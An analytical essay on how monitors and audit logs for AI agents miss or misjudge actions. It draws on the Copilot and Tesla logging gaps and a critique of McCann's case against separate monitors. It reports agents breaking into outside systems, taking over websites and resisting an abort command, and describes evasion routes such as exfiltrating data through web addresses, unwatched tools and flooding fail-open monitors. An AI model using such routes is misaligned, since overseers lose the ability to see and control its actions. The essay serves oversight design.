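Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can find and summarise a company's documents. When it reads a file for an employee, the company's audit log should show which file it read. In July 2025, the security company Pistachio discovered that this didn't always happen. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that its researcher noticed missing entries while testing a product feature that relied on them. He then found that a user could also cause the omission on purpose.

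This is a clear example of a missed event. heise online's *AI assistant* describes the result as an empty log entry. Someone who knows that the entry should name a file could notice the gap, but a monitor that searches the log for a particular document would find nothing and could easily report that nobody had opened it.

Microsoft fixed the fault on August 17, about six weeks after Pistachio reported it. But another security researcher, Michael Bargury, had found and disclosed it a year earlier. Microsoft told Pistachio that it did not plan to inform customers, and that the fault would not get an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities because customers didn't need to install anything. That reasoning makes sense for the software, but the fix did not restore entries missing from old logs, so a customer investigating an earlier leak would need to know that the log might be incomplete.

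A similar fault affected Copilot Studio, the Microsoft product that companies use to build their own agents. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, found that from at least August 29 to September 25, 2025, the service failed to log certain administrative actions involving the sharing, authentication, logging and publication of agents. An administrator could therefore have changed who could use an agent, or what the agent logged, without leaving the usual record. Changes like these should prompt anyone maintaining a separate monitor to retest it.

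### Crashes that Tesla's telemetry missed

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed while a human driver supervises. The car can report a crash to Tesla over a mobile connection, but the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), found a gap in the data Tesla collects from its cars. In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), NHTSA concluded that Tesla did not know about some crashes involving Autopilot, including severe ones.

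Tesla's telemetry could miss both minor crashes and very severe ones. Tesla largely received data only on crashes that had set off an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tensioner. In 2021, airbags deployed in 18% of the crashes that US police recorded. A car could also send its report only if it had a mobile signal and the crash had not damaged its antenna.

A gap like this can distort safety statistics. Tesla usually publishes its crash rates as miles driven per deployment of such a device. If Tesla's crashes resembled the national average, counting only those with airbag deployments would leave out more than four in five of the crashes in police records. Comparing Tesla's rate with one based on all police-recorded crashes would then make its cars look about 5.6 times as safe as they are. A comparison of Tesla's own figures for driving with and without Autopilot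 would be less distorted, since both use the same threshold.

NHTSA found the gap through other sources of crash reports, which included Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned of through telemetry. Its review covered 956 crashes going back to early 2018, so some of the omissions may have gone unnoticed for years. NHTSA marked the result as indeterminate for 131 of the 956 crashes (14%). Tesla's telemetry still had advantages over the methods of many competitors, who relied mainly on customers to report crashes.

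The same investigation found errors in another monitor, which checks whether the driver is paying attention. Drivers had crashed while using Autopilot even though they had met this monitor's requirements. In 59 of 109 frontal crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. Among 135 incidents in which NHTSA could tell how the driver responded, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Although this monitor checked a person rather than an AI system, it failed in a familiar way, by accepting signs of attention from drivers who were not attentive enough.

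Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's controls, and NHTSA opened a query in 2024 into whether the remedy was working. A further reporting problem came to light in August 2025. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Tesla had submitted crash reports "several months or more" after the crashes, although the rules generally required them within one or five days of the company learning of a crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed it. That October, NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it had identified numerous late reports and was investigating whether Tesla had complied with the reporting rules. Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026) still listed this audit as open in late April 2026.

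### Why these cases give no rate

These cases can't show how often monitors and AI systems disagree, because they include only mismatches that somebody discovered and made public. The discoveries often depended on luck. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its transcripts, the fourth incident emerged because staff were preparing files for an outside investigator, and Pistachio happened to be testing a feature that needed Microsoft's log. A mismatch can remain hidden indefinitely if nobody has a second record or a reason to look.

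In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, Gallagher, Manson and Robertson quote Gregory Allen, a former AI official at the US Department of Defense. He said that Anthropic found the break-ins because it started looking, and that nobody knows how widespread hacking by autonomous AI systems is.

Companies don't always publish the problems they discover, either. Microsoft had no plans to announce the gap in its audit log. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, OpenAI did not disclose an incident in which its agents took over a German-language wiki and other websites until Reuters made it public. OpenAI has since introduced a framework for publishing such cases more regularly, but ITPro reports that the company warned that its reports of individual incidents do not reflect how often its models misbehave.

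Even Anthropic's unusually large searches do not provide a usable incident rate. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while seven out of 481 million is about one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, mainly because its total includes a huge number of transcripts from other kinds of work, many of which may never have given a model a chance to attack an outside system. Neither rate accounts for incidents that the searches missed.

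## Must a separate monitor diverge from the system it watches?

Separate monitors often diverge from the systems they watch, and McCann claims that they must. He works for Mashin, Inc. *Governed Metaprogramming for Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes the company's software for running AI workflows, which puts every requested action through a built-in check. His argument against separate monitors favours this approach, so each step is worth checking.

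### Four premises and two conclusions

The argument rests on four premises:

1. The monitor is a distinct system from the one it watches.
2. It receives only what the primary system exposes.
3. Some of the primary system's effects lie outside that view, such as a direct call to an outside service.
4. Agents perform hundreds or thousands of actions per task.

McCann first concludes that separation "creates inevitable divergence", but later makes the weaker claim that separate records "can always diverge". The first two premises support only the weaker claim, because separation allows two things to differ but doesn't make them differ.

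A separate monitor does not have to diverge from the system it watches. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) describes one that receives a program's actions one at a time and can stop the program before each of them. If the forbidden actions form a fixed list and no action bypasses the monitor, it prevents every forbidden action and never stops a program that has not attempted one.

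McCann needs the third premise to get from "can" to "will", and it doesn't follow from the first two. He himself states it conditionally, saying that if the primary system has a pathway the monitor doesn't observe, effects on that pathway are ungoverned. Whether such a pathway exists depends on the system. Today's agents often have one, as the scripts, scheduled jobs and unmonitored workloads described earlier show. But an engineer can sometimes close a pathway, and then the premise is false for that system.

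Even an unseen effect doesn't guarantee a wrong verdict, because later events may reveal it.

### The 99% calculation

McCann uses the fourth premise to turn a small gap into a near certainty. Suppose a monitor covers 99% of effect pathways, so that each action has a 1% chance of going unseen. If the actions are independent, the chance that the monitor receives all *n* of them is 0.99^*n*, and the chance that it misses at least one is

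1 − 0.99^*n*.

That is 63% after 100 actions and 99.996% after 1,000. McCann concludes that 99% coverage is inadequate for agents.

The arithmetic is right, but it treats a share of pathways as if it were a share of actions. Suppose an agent has 100 tools and one of them is unwatched. If the agent uses that tool for one action in 10,000, a 1,000-action task has about a 9.5% chance of including an unseen action. If the unwatched tool is the one that runs scripts, the agent may use it constantly, and the chance could be close to 100% after a few dozen actions. The company can infer very little from covering 99% of the tools unless it also knows how often the agent uses the remaining one.

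A larger problem is that an unseen action need not be a violation. If the agent reads a help page through an unwatched tool, the record is incomplete, but nobody has been harmed. With coverage *c* and violation rate *v*, the chance that an action is both unseen and a violation is (1 − *c*)*v*, provided that violations are no more common among unseen actions than among the rest. The chance of at least one unseen violation is then

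1 − (1 − (1 − *c*)*v*)^*n*.

With *c* = 0.99, *v* = 1 in 10,000 and *n* = 1,000, this is about 0.1%, roughly a thousandth of McCann's figure for the same task.

On these numbers, the company should worry more about violations that its monitor receives and misjudges. If the detection rate is 0.8, the chance of at least one such violation in the same task is about 2%, which is 20 times as high.

The compounding that McCann describes does appear at a larger scale, since a company that runs 1,000 such tasks a day has a 63% chance each day of at least one unseen violation. These estimates may also be too low, because they assume that violations are equally common among seen and unseen actions. If violations are 100 times as common among unseen actions, the chance for a single task rises from 0.1% to about 9.5%, and an agent that deliberately chose unwatched routes could push it much higher.

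McCann's calculation also assumes that gaps occur independently, whereas real gaps tend to cluster. Suppose the agent uses one unmonitored tool for every action in 1% of tasks and never uses it in the others. If all tasks are equally long, coverage is still 99%, but the monitor misses 1% of tasks entirely while receiving every action in the rest.

| Task of 1,000 actions, *c* = 0.99 | Gaps spread evenly | Gaps confined to 1% of tasks |
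|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one unseen action | 99.996% | 1% |
| Average number of unseen actions per task | 10 | 10 |
| Unseen actions in an affected task | about 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance of at least one unseen violation (*v* = 1 in 10,000) | 0.100% | 0.095% |

When gaps cluster into whole tasks, the formula must use the number of tasks instead of actions, so it takes 100 tasks to reach 63%. The chance of an unseen violation hardly changes, but the monitor is much less likely to notice signs of one. If a task is missing ten actions, the monitor still has 990 events that may hint at them, whereas it has none if the whole task is unseen.

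The known gaps look more like the clustered case. OpenAI's unmonitored runs came mainly from custom and local setups, and Anthropic's July search left out a whole set of transcripts.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

McCann also appeals to Rice's 1953 theorem, which concerns what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have a behavioral property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has it. "Never deletes an account without approval" is such a property.

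This is because a program's behaviour can depend on a question that no algorithm can answer in general. Suppose the company's agent writes a program that runs a long search and deletes an account without approval if the search ever ends. The program breaks the rule exactly when the search ends. A procedure that could judge every such program could also determine, for any search, whether it ends, and Turing proved that no procedure can do that.

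*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem as of November 2026. Tests that ran the program for up to a million steps all permitted it.

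McCann concludes that no tool can analyze arbitrary programs in advance and determine which will break a rule. That conclusion follows. He adds that no runtime monitor can determine, in general, whether an arbitrary program's next action will be a violation. This is true if the monitor must predict the action, since the program might compute for years before doing anything. But instead of predicting, a blocking monitor can wait until the program tries to delete an account, then check for an approval.

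Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider made the point in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006) that monitors can enforce some rules even when no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will obey them, because a monitor acts when a prohibited event is about to occur. Checking a finite trace is easier still, since a monitor can read the whole list of events and look for a deletion without an earlier approval. Rice's theorem doesn't apply, because the monitor checks what one run did and not everything a program might do.

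McCann uses the same distinction to avoid the limit set by Rice's theorem. He proposes checking structured requests for actions instead of the programs that make them. *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (McCann, 2026) proves that such checks always finish with a yes or no, although they can't determine whether a program will ever halt. McCann notes that his theorems describe a formal model, not compiled software. A tool call is also a structured request, even when another team's monitor reads it, so Rice's theorem gives no reason to prefer a built-in check over a separate one.

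McCann's case against monitoring doesn't depend on Rice's theorem. He writes that monitoring fails for a different reason than content filtering does. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. A mechanism may be unable to observe the events that matter, in which case no mechanism with the same view could enforce the rule, or it may lack the computing power to use what it observes. Rice's theorem concerns the second kind of failure, while McCann's four premises concern the first.

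The computational limit does affect a monitor when the action it must judge is handing over a program. Suppose the agent saves a script for the computer's scheduler to run overnight, and the company forbids it to save any script that would delete accounts. The monitor must judge the script from its text, and Amer and colleagues prove that no monitor can judge every such case correctly. If a monitor also checks the deletion when the script runs overnight, it can block the deletion without analyzing the script.

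Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they treat every tool request as a program to run. They count a request as dangerous if the program behaves like a known dangerous one. Their proof uses an agent that runs one program and, if it finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting the danger then means predicting whether the first program finishes, which is undecidable in general. Limits on context, values and running time make the question decidable, but it is still PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. This is good evidence against certifying an agent in advance, but it doesn't show that a monitor will misreport the actions it receives.

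Undecidability also doesn't imply any particular error rate. Amer and colleagues point out that a finite set of outputs accounts for nearly everything a model is likely to produce. In principle, a guard could store the right answer for each of those outputs and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden output and would rarely block a permitted one. Nobody has a general method for building such a list, but because the list exists, Rice's theorem alone can't show that errors are common.

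Pérez-Acle tested the obstruction in practice with simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that it is "adversarial rather than typical". This is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but less so about an agent that writes programs to get past a check.

### Which rules a monitor can check or enforce

A monitor that receives every action still can't enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that something bad must never happen. Any run that breaks such a rule does so at a definite point, and nothing later can repair it.

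His example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. Like the monitor for the earlier backup rule, this one has to store only one fact, whether the program has read a file. Once the program has read one, the monitor stops it at its first attempt to send.

Bollig calls a rule *monitorable* if, whatever has happened so far, the run could still continue in a way that gives a definite verdict on whether the rule was followed. A rule can fail this test even when the monitor misses nothing. Suppose the company requires the agent to make a backup at some point after every deletion. A missing backup may still come, and after any backup the agent may delete something else and never back up again, so the monitor will return "unknown" for as long as the run goes on.

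The table below applies these results to rules for the company's agent, assuming that the monitor receives every action and that the run could continue indefinitely.

| Rule | Can a monitor confirm a breach? | Can it confirm compliance? | Can it enforce the rule by blocking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never delete an account without approval | Yes | No | Yes |
| Send the engineer a report at some point | No | Yes | No |
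| Make a backup at some point after every deletion | No | No | No |
| Make a backup within ten minutes of every deletion | Yes | No | No |
| Never let a public report depend on a customer's secret | No | No | Only by enforcing a stricter rule |

The ten-minute rule is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it, because it can't stop the clock or make the backup itself. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) explains such cases by separating actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for a short period after a failed attempt, because it can refuse the login even though it can't prevent the failed attempt or the passage of time. It can't enforce a rule that every request must lead to a delivery within a time limit, because the breach happens when time runs out.

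The secrecy rule is unenforceable for another reason. A report depends on a secret if the agent would have written something else had the secret been different, and a trace of one run doesn't show what the agent would have written. Schneider notes that a monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead. For example, it could ban all public reports after the agent has read any customer's file, though this would block many harmless reports.

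Pérez-Acle points out the asymmetry in the first row. Watching a program can prove that it broke a prohibition, but can never prove that it won't, because its next action may be the forbidden one. The company's tasks do end, however, so an auditor with the complete record of a task can say definitely whether the agent made a backup after each deletion.

Many rules also require a judgement that no exact check can make. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers an assistant that sends email and makes payments. A monitor can exactly enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient by keeping a running total. It can also enforce a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. But a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients depends on recognising personal information, and a model that does this will make mistakes.

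Ray shows that for any given information about an action, there is a best possible trade-off between missed violations and false alarms. Adding rules or judges that use the same information can't improve on it. Even the company's apparently simple rule against deleting customer accounts depends on judging which accounts belong to customers.

A judge's results on recorded runs may not predict how well it will do once it can block actions, because blocking changes what the agent tries next, as in Anthropic's replay of the Mythos 5 incident. Ray proves that records of an agent running without such a gate are not always enough to determine how the gate will perform.

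### Tools combined in ways nobody listed

McCann's argument that nobody can know an agent's coverage in advance is better than the 99% calculation. A web server can do much the same things every day until someone changes its code. An agent with tools can combine them in sequences that its designers never considered, and every new tool multiplies the possibilities. With ten tools and ten possible settings for each, an agent has 100 possible calls at every step and 10^40 possible sequences of 20 calls.

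According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a language model determines an agent's actions, their order and their number while the agent runs, and how a policy applies to a step depends on the steps before it. Franco and Gershenson add that agents that are safe individually can behave unsafely as a group, so testing each agent separately isn't enough to show that the group is safe.

In McCann's example, an agent can send email, query a database and browse the web, and a filter checks its outgoing email for sensitive information. The agent queries the database for sensitive data, encodes the result in a web address and opens that address with the browsing tool. The data leaves the company without passing through the filter.

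But the designers in this example knew about the browsing tool and chose not to monitor it. If they had monitored all three tools, every call would have reached the monitor, however the agent combined them. The monitor would still have had to recognise sensitive data inside a web address, and might well have failed. Unexpected combinations of monitored tools therefore lower the detection rate without reducing coverage.

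Coverage falls when the agent finds a route that bypasses the watched tools, such as the script that opened its own connection to the company's database. An agent that can write and run code has many such routes. Schneider gave a similar warning in 2000 about his own example, a rule against sending messages. The rule works only if its author has identified every way to send one, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

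The company can monitor the exits instead of listing every route. If the agent's machine has only one connection to the outside world and the monitor receives all the traffic on it, no combination of tools inside the machine creates a second exit. However, the semantic gap would be wider than it is with tool calls. The company would also be relying on the machine having no other exit, and both Anthropic's test environments and OpenAI's sandbox turned out to have one.

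So the company has to estimate the monitor's coverage by comparing the monitor's records with independent ones, because a list of tools or a network diagram can't establish it. This makes it hard to promise that a monitor misses nothing, but it doesn't make divergence inevitable, because coverage that nobody can verify in advance may still be complete.

Unforeseen routes are also a problem for systems with built-in checks, McCann's proposed alternative. *Governed Metaprogramming for Intelligent Systems* acknowledges that a system can check everything a running program does and still have an "escape hatch" if it doesn't check the new programs it generates.

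## Does recording actions where they are carried out close the gap?

As an alternative, McCann proposes *inline recording*, in which the component that permits or carries out an action also writes the record of it. This removes one common cause of record divergence. If the company's database itself wrote an entry for every deletion, the log would include those made by the agent's script, since no program can delete a row without going through the database.

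McCann's claim is much stronger, however. He writes that an integrated record "cannot diverge from execution because they are the same thing".

### Programs that can only ask

In McCann's design, a workflow's code can't send an email or change a file directly. It returns *directives*, structured requests for such actions, and a single component called the interpreter handles them. According to *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (McCann, 2026), the interpreter first checks the code's trust level, then whether the code has the required permission, and then whether the workflow has reached a stage that allows the action. If these checks pass, it performs the action, examines the result and writes a record.

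Each record includes a *hash* of the one before it. A hash is a short value computed from some data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the hash. With H as the function that computes hashes, the formula is

record hash = H(directive hash, decision hash, result hash, previous record hash).

The design works only if the code has no other way to act. McCann first relied on scanning the code for forbidden components, but acknowledges that a determined programmer could get around the scan. He now compiles code to a restricted form of WebAssembly, a program format in which code can call only the functions its host supplies. The host supplies functions for processing data and creating directives, but none that perform actions. Code in other formats still gets only the scan, or no check during development. Most existing agent frameworks would need rebuilding because they mix computing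 with acting.

Even then, some effects can go unrecorded. One of McCann's directives runs a command, and unless something else confines that command, its own effects stay out of the record, as the script's did.

Inline recording also does not establish whether an action is acceptable. *Certified Purity* concedes that code can meet its standard while hiding secrets in a web address, as in McCann's earlier example, so a later check still has to detect them.

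### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended that the US Air Force use a single checkpoint, called a *reference monitor*, on computers shared by people with different security clearances. The monitor checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. It must be tamper-proof, always run, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

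Anderson applied these conditions to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer, and found that it did not meet them. The hardware checked that each user's program stayed within its own area of memory, but not while the operating system was working on the program's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the checkpoint either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

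McCann's interpreter always runs for code compiled to the restricted format, but it is harder to say whether it is small enough to verify. He lists five parts that must work correctly, including the WebAssembly runtime and the host-supplied functions, which people currently verify by reading the code. In *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026), he adds that the Erlang virtual machine and the operating system also lie between his proofs and the running software.

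Parts of a single system can also become inconsistent with each other. When McCann compared the software with its specification on random requests, the results differed on the 188th. The interpreter refused a command that the specification allowed, because it checked for a permission that was missing from the system's list of permissions. Refusing the command was the safer way to fail, and after McCann fixed the mistake, more than 70,000 random inputs produced no differences. But the mistake resembles the renamed field that silently disabled the company's monitoring rule, even though this case involved no separate monitor.

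Anderson's concept assumes that the hardware works. That assumption is fairly harmless for a component that only grants permission, since a crash before permission is granted also prevents the action. It matters much more for a component that keeps records, because a crash can come between an action and its record.

### A refund interrupted by a crash

Suppose the agent has to use a bank's online service to refund $120 to each of the 37 customers whose accounts it deleted. The software that pays the refunds also logs them, and it can crash between any two steps. The outcome of a crash depends on the order of the steps.

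| When the software crashes | Log "paid", then pay | Pay, then log "paid" | Log the intent, pay, log the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the payment | The log shows a payment that never happened | No payment and no record | Intent without a result: unknown |
| Just after the payment | The log is right | The payment has no record | Intent without a result: unknown |

McCann's interpreter follows the middle order. Its record hash includes the result, so it can't complete the record until the payment has gone through. If it crashes after the payment but before completing the record, the bank has paid and the log doesn't show it. After a restart, the software may well pay the customer again.

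One of McCann's theorems states that every effect has a record. The crash isn't a counterexample, because *Mechanized Foundations* excludes hardware faults and models the steps as an uninterrupted sequence. His main computer-checked theorem is weaker, because it requires a check before any effect but no record afterwards. In a real system, putting the payment and its record in one component shortens the time between them, but they remain two events.

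If the software logs its intent before each payment, a crash during the payment at least leaves a visible gap, an intent with no recorded result. But the log looks the same whether or not the bank paid, so the monitor's verdict has to be "unknown" until someone checks with the bank. If the software crashes once a day and spends 1% of its time waiting for the bank, only about four crashes a year will happen during a payment. There would be more if problems with the bank's connection caused the crashes.

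### Databases and request numbers

A database can avoid the problem for its own contents by treating the deletion of an account and the new log entry as one *transaction*. It writes both changes to a journal, followed by a single mark that commits them. After a crash, it discards any changes without that mark, so either both changes survive or neither does. McCann compares his design to a database that enforces its own rules, and his claim is close to true when the action and its record are stored in the same database.

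The bank, however, keeps its accounts on its own computers. To commit its log entry and the payment together, the company would need the bank to hold the payment ready until the company's database was also ready to commit. Protocols for this exist, but outside services rarely offer them to customers.

Many services accept a unique number with each request. The company saves the number with the intent and sends it with the payment. After a crash, the company resends the request with the same number. If the bank has already paid, it returns the original result instead of paying twice. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) shows that repeating a request until the service acknowledges it produces exactly one effect, provided that the service never carries out two requests with the same number and returns the original outcome for repeats.

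Checking for an earlier refund before sending another is less reliable. If the bank takes a few minutes to show new payments, the company may find no refund, send another, and then see both arrive. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* proves that checking alone cannot guarantee a single effect when effects may appear late. It also counts a double charge as a duplicate even if someone later refunds it.

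The company must assign the number when it decides to make the refund, not compute it from the payment's details. A customer who lost two accounts may be owed $120 twice, and a number computed from the name and amount would make the bank treat the second refund as a repeat.

*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) tested this shortcut on recorded runs in AppWorld, the simulated apps described earlier. In 30 of the 143 cases it examined where an agent's code had stopped partway through its changes, the agent's attempt to recover did harm that remained at the end of the run. Numbers computed from the content of each call would have matched every harmful change in only 14 to 18 of those 30 cases. The numbers would also have matched changes that the task required in 30 episodes. No numbering scheme helps when the agent makes a new mistake while recovering, such as ordering the wrong product.

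A system can also prevent a second payment without knowing whether the first one happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, interrupted an agent's tool calls and replayed them. Across 200 pairs of crashes and replays, the full system repeated no effects, while each of the simpler versions repeated 117. When Xu switched off the step that compares the log with the outside system, the system still repeated no effects, but all 100 crashes that followed an effect left its outcome ambiguous.

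### The cost of recording in line

McCann reports that his checks and records take almost no time. Over 50 runs on an Apple computer, the median was 0.23 milliseconds with governance and 0.24 without it. The mean was higher with governance, at 0.32 milliseconds compared with 0.26. Extra checks can't make software faster, so the lower median must come from noise or from the setup. The governed runs used a supervised process, which the direct runs bypassed. Passing a 4-kilobyte set of governance data between processes added a median of 0.38 milliseconds, more than the governed run took.

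McCann doesn't mention waiting for records to reach the disk during the test. That wait matters for the refund because a power cut erases any record still in memory. Ferrando found that writing out each audit record immediately, instead of collecting several first, added only about 0.01 milliseconds, but this didn't include forcing the operating system to store the record on disk. Xu measured a far larger slowdown, with the full system reaching about one-seventh the throughput of a version that let actions proceed when its safeguards failed, though the full system also did much more than keep a log.

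Delays of this size may not matter to a single agent, since McCann puts a typical call to a language model at around 800 milliseconds. They could matter to a component that handles payments for thousands of agents at once, but a test of 50 runs on one computer can't show whether they do.

### What a chain of hashes proves

*aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, explains how to build such a chain. Each row of the log contains its number, its contents, the previous row's hash, and its own hash, which is computed from the other three. Suppose the log has 100 rows and someone changes a refund in row 20 from $120 to $12. Row 20 no longer matches its hash. If they recalculate that hash, row 21 no longer matches, and so on, so to hide the change they must recalculate all 81 hashes from row 20 to row 100.

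Anyone who controls the whole log can do that easily, and the new chain will pass every internal check. *aiAuthZ* therefore recommends storing the latest hash somewhere the log's operator can't change it. The stored hash also lets a checker detect rows deleted from the end of the log, which internal checks can't do. McCann proves that any initial part of a valid chain is itself valid, so if someone deletes the last ten rows of a 100-row log, the other 90 still pass.

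Few agent systems have even this much protection. *Auditable Agents* found that only two of the approaches it surveyed made tampering detectable or protected their records cryptographically.

A perfect chain can still contain false records. Suppose a mix-up between cents and dollars makes the refund software log $120 but send the bank an order to pay $12,000. The chain will preserve the wrong amount. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that stored hashes can prove that a record existed and hasn't changed, but don't by themselves prove that it is true or that anyone authorised the action. A chain also doesn't show that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a hash-chained recorder for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because the recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

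*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that tested both weaknesses. Researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. With so few cases, a method that catches 90% of such errors would still catch all 28 about 5% of the time. The hash chain's result is less surprising, because a chain has nothing to detect when the software omits an entry or writes a false one in the first place.

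### What a separate record adds

The outside log succeeded because the software fault hadn't affected it. In the refund example, one component chooses the amount, pays it and logs it, so a single bug can corrupt both the payment and the log. The bank's statement would show $12,000, and it can contradict the company's log because the bank didn't copy its figures from that log. NHTSA also used outside records to find the gap in Tesla's telemetry.

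Separation also protects records from the people and programs they describe. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that US government security standards already call for separating duties and for protecting audit information from unauthorised changes and deletion. An append-only log does not provide this protection by itself if the operator whose actions it records also runs it.

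Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, argues for keeping the monitor separate in tests where developers relax some safeguards to see what a model will do. A monitor inside the test environment could fail along with those safeguards, or the agent could tamper with it. Lu puts the monitor and its records outside the agent's sandbox and feeds them through a one-way channel. The monitor collects tool calls and network activity, but never queries the agent, changes its inputs, or stores findings where the agent could read them.

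This makes the agent less likely to notice the monitor and change its behaviour, though Lu accepts that it still might. But it also means that the monitor can't get information by questioning the agent.

Lu also proposes an independent verifier that checks, after an order to shut an agent down, whether the agent and the programs it started have stopped and whether their access has ended. Neither the agents nor the software that carries out the shutdown can alter the verifier's criteria or records. An inline recorder, by contrast, might log "stopped" as soon as it had sent the command. A check for running processes would have exposed the failed abort command in the fourth break-in that Anthropic found.

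Lu offers these as design patterns and doesn't test them. They also still face the problems of any separate monitor. Lu acknowledges that supervisors can share the same mistakes and that the verifier has to check again after a configuration change.

### Combining observation and blocking

A company can combine the two approaches. Ferrando's system can block some actions and only observes others, while the monitors remain separate programs that each receive only the information they need. In a test with 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe, one monitor checked the order and age of approvals and backups, and another checked where reports were going and what they contained. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through, but together they blocked all six and none of the 28 safe ones.

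The requests were designed for the test, so these results don't predict detection rates in ordinary use. A second test, which required an approval for each incident before the agent could send a report about it, showed that such a gate depends on complete records. When Ferrando removed the labels that linked events to incidents, an approval for one incident let through a report about another. When the monitor received events from only one of the two tools involved, it blocked both legitimate reports because it had no record of their approval.

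Ferrando proves that a gate prevents every unsafe effect under four conditions. Every effect must pass through the gate, a mandatory monitor must reject every unsafe action, and a rejection or failure must stop the action. The gate must also handle actions one at a time. Suppose the company limits refunds to $1,000 a day and has already paid $800. If the gate judges two $120 refunds at the same time, each seems to bring the total to $920, but together they bring it to $1,040.

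The company also has to decide what happens when no verdict arrives, perhaps because the monitor has crashed or taken too long. A *fail-open* gate lets the action proceed, and a *fail-closed* gate refuses it. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a month, 1% of them violations, and the monitor returns no verdict for 50 of them. If its failures are unrelated to what the agent is doing, failing open lets through one violation every two months on average. Failing closed blocks that violation but also refuses about 99 permitted actions.

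That may be worthwhile for refunds but not for reading documentation, so the company can set a separate policy for each kind of action. Failing open becomes riskier if the agent can make the monitor fail, for example by flooding it with requests.

The same choice applies when the log fails. If the software can't record that it intends to pay, it can refuse to pay, but if it can't record the result, the money has already gone. When Xu made attempts to save evidence fail, 75 of 100 trials on each of two operating systems remained unresolved.

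Some activity is outside the control of these gates. Ferrando's gate can hold calls to tools that a developer has wrapped in the monitoring code, but it observes many of the steps inside a workflow without controlling them, and it can't control a program that contacts a service without the wrapper. It also doesn't protect itself from malicious code running in the same process, so it doesn't meet Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof. If the agent delegates a refund to another company's agent, the gate can refuse to send the request, but once the request is sent, the gate receives only the updates that the other company's agent sends back.

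## What can an overseer conclude from a clean log?

Suppose the company's monitor reports no violations for a month. The agent may have followed every rule, but the log would look the same if its violations had never reached the monitor, or if the monitor had misjudged them. To tell how likely each explanation is, the company has to measure *c* and *d*, which it can't do from the monitor's records alone.

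### Four ways to look for missing events

| Method | Loss it can reveal | Loss it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered events | Events that disappear after the recorder has numbered them | Actions that never produced an event, and events lost at the end of a sequence |
| Regular test signals | A recorder or connection that has stopped | Loss of some kinds of event while the signals keep arriving |
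| Planted known events | Broken instrumentation, filters or rules on the routes tested | Failures on routes nobody thought to test |
| Reconciliation with bank, billing or database records | Effects that the outside record contains and the log doesn't | Effects that leave no outside record |

The database tool could number its events as it creates them, so that a missing event leaves a visible gap in the numbers. The tool has to assign the numbers before anything can drop an event. If a later stage assigns them after filtering, the sequence will have no gaps, however many events the filter removed.

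Event numbers also can't show that the end of a sequence is missing. If the recorder fails after event 480, the monitor still has a list with no gaps. To detect such losses, the recorder can send a regular test signal, often called a heartbeat, containing the latest event number. If it sends one every minute and the signals stop, the company learns within about a minute that the recorder or its connection has failed. If a signal arrives with the number 500 when the last event received was 480, 20 events are missing.

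The signals need to be treated the same way as the events. If heartbeats count as warnings and deletions as routine, the severity filter described earlier will pass every heartbeat and drop every deletion.

Neither method would have exposed the script that opened its own connection to the database, because an action that produces no event doesn't use up a number. Planted events, such as the dummy-account deletions suggested earlier for retesting, can expose such a route if someone thinks to test it. Suppose the company plants 200 of these deletions, 190 reach the monitor, and it flags 152. Then, for the planted deletions, *c* is 190/200, or 0.95, and *d* is 152/190, or 0.8. Counting the two stages separately shows whether the instrumentation or the monitor needs repair.

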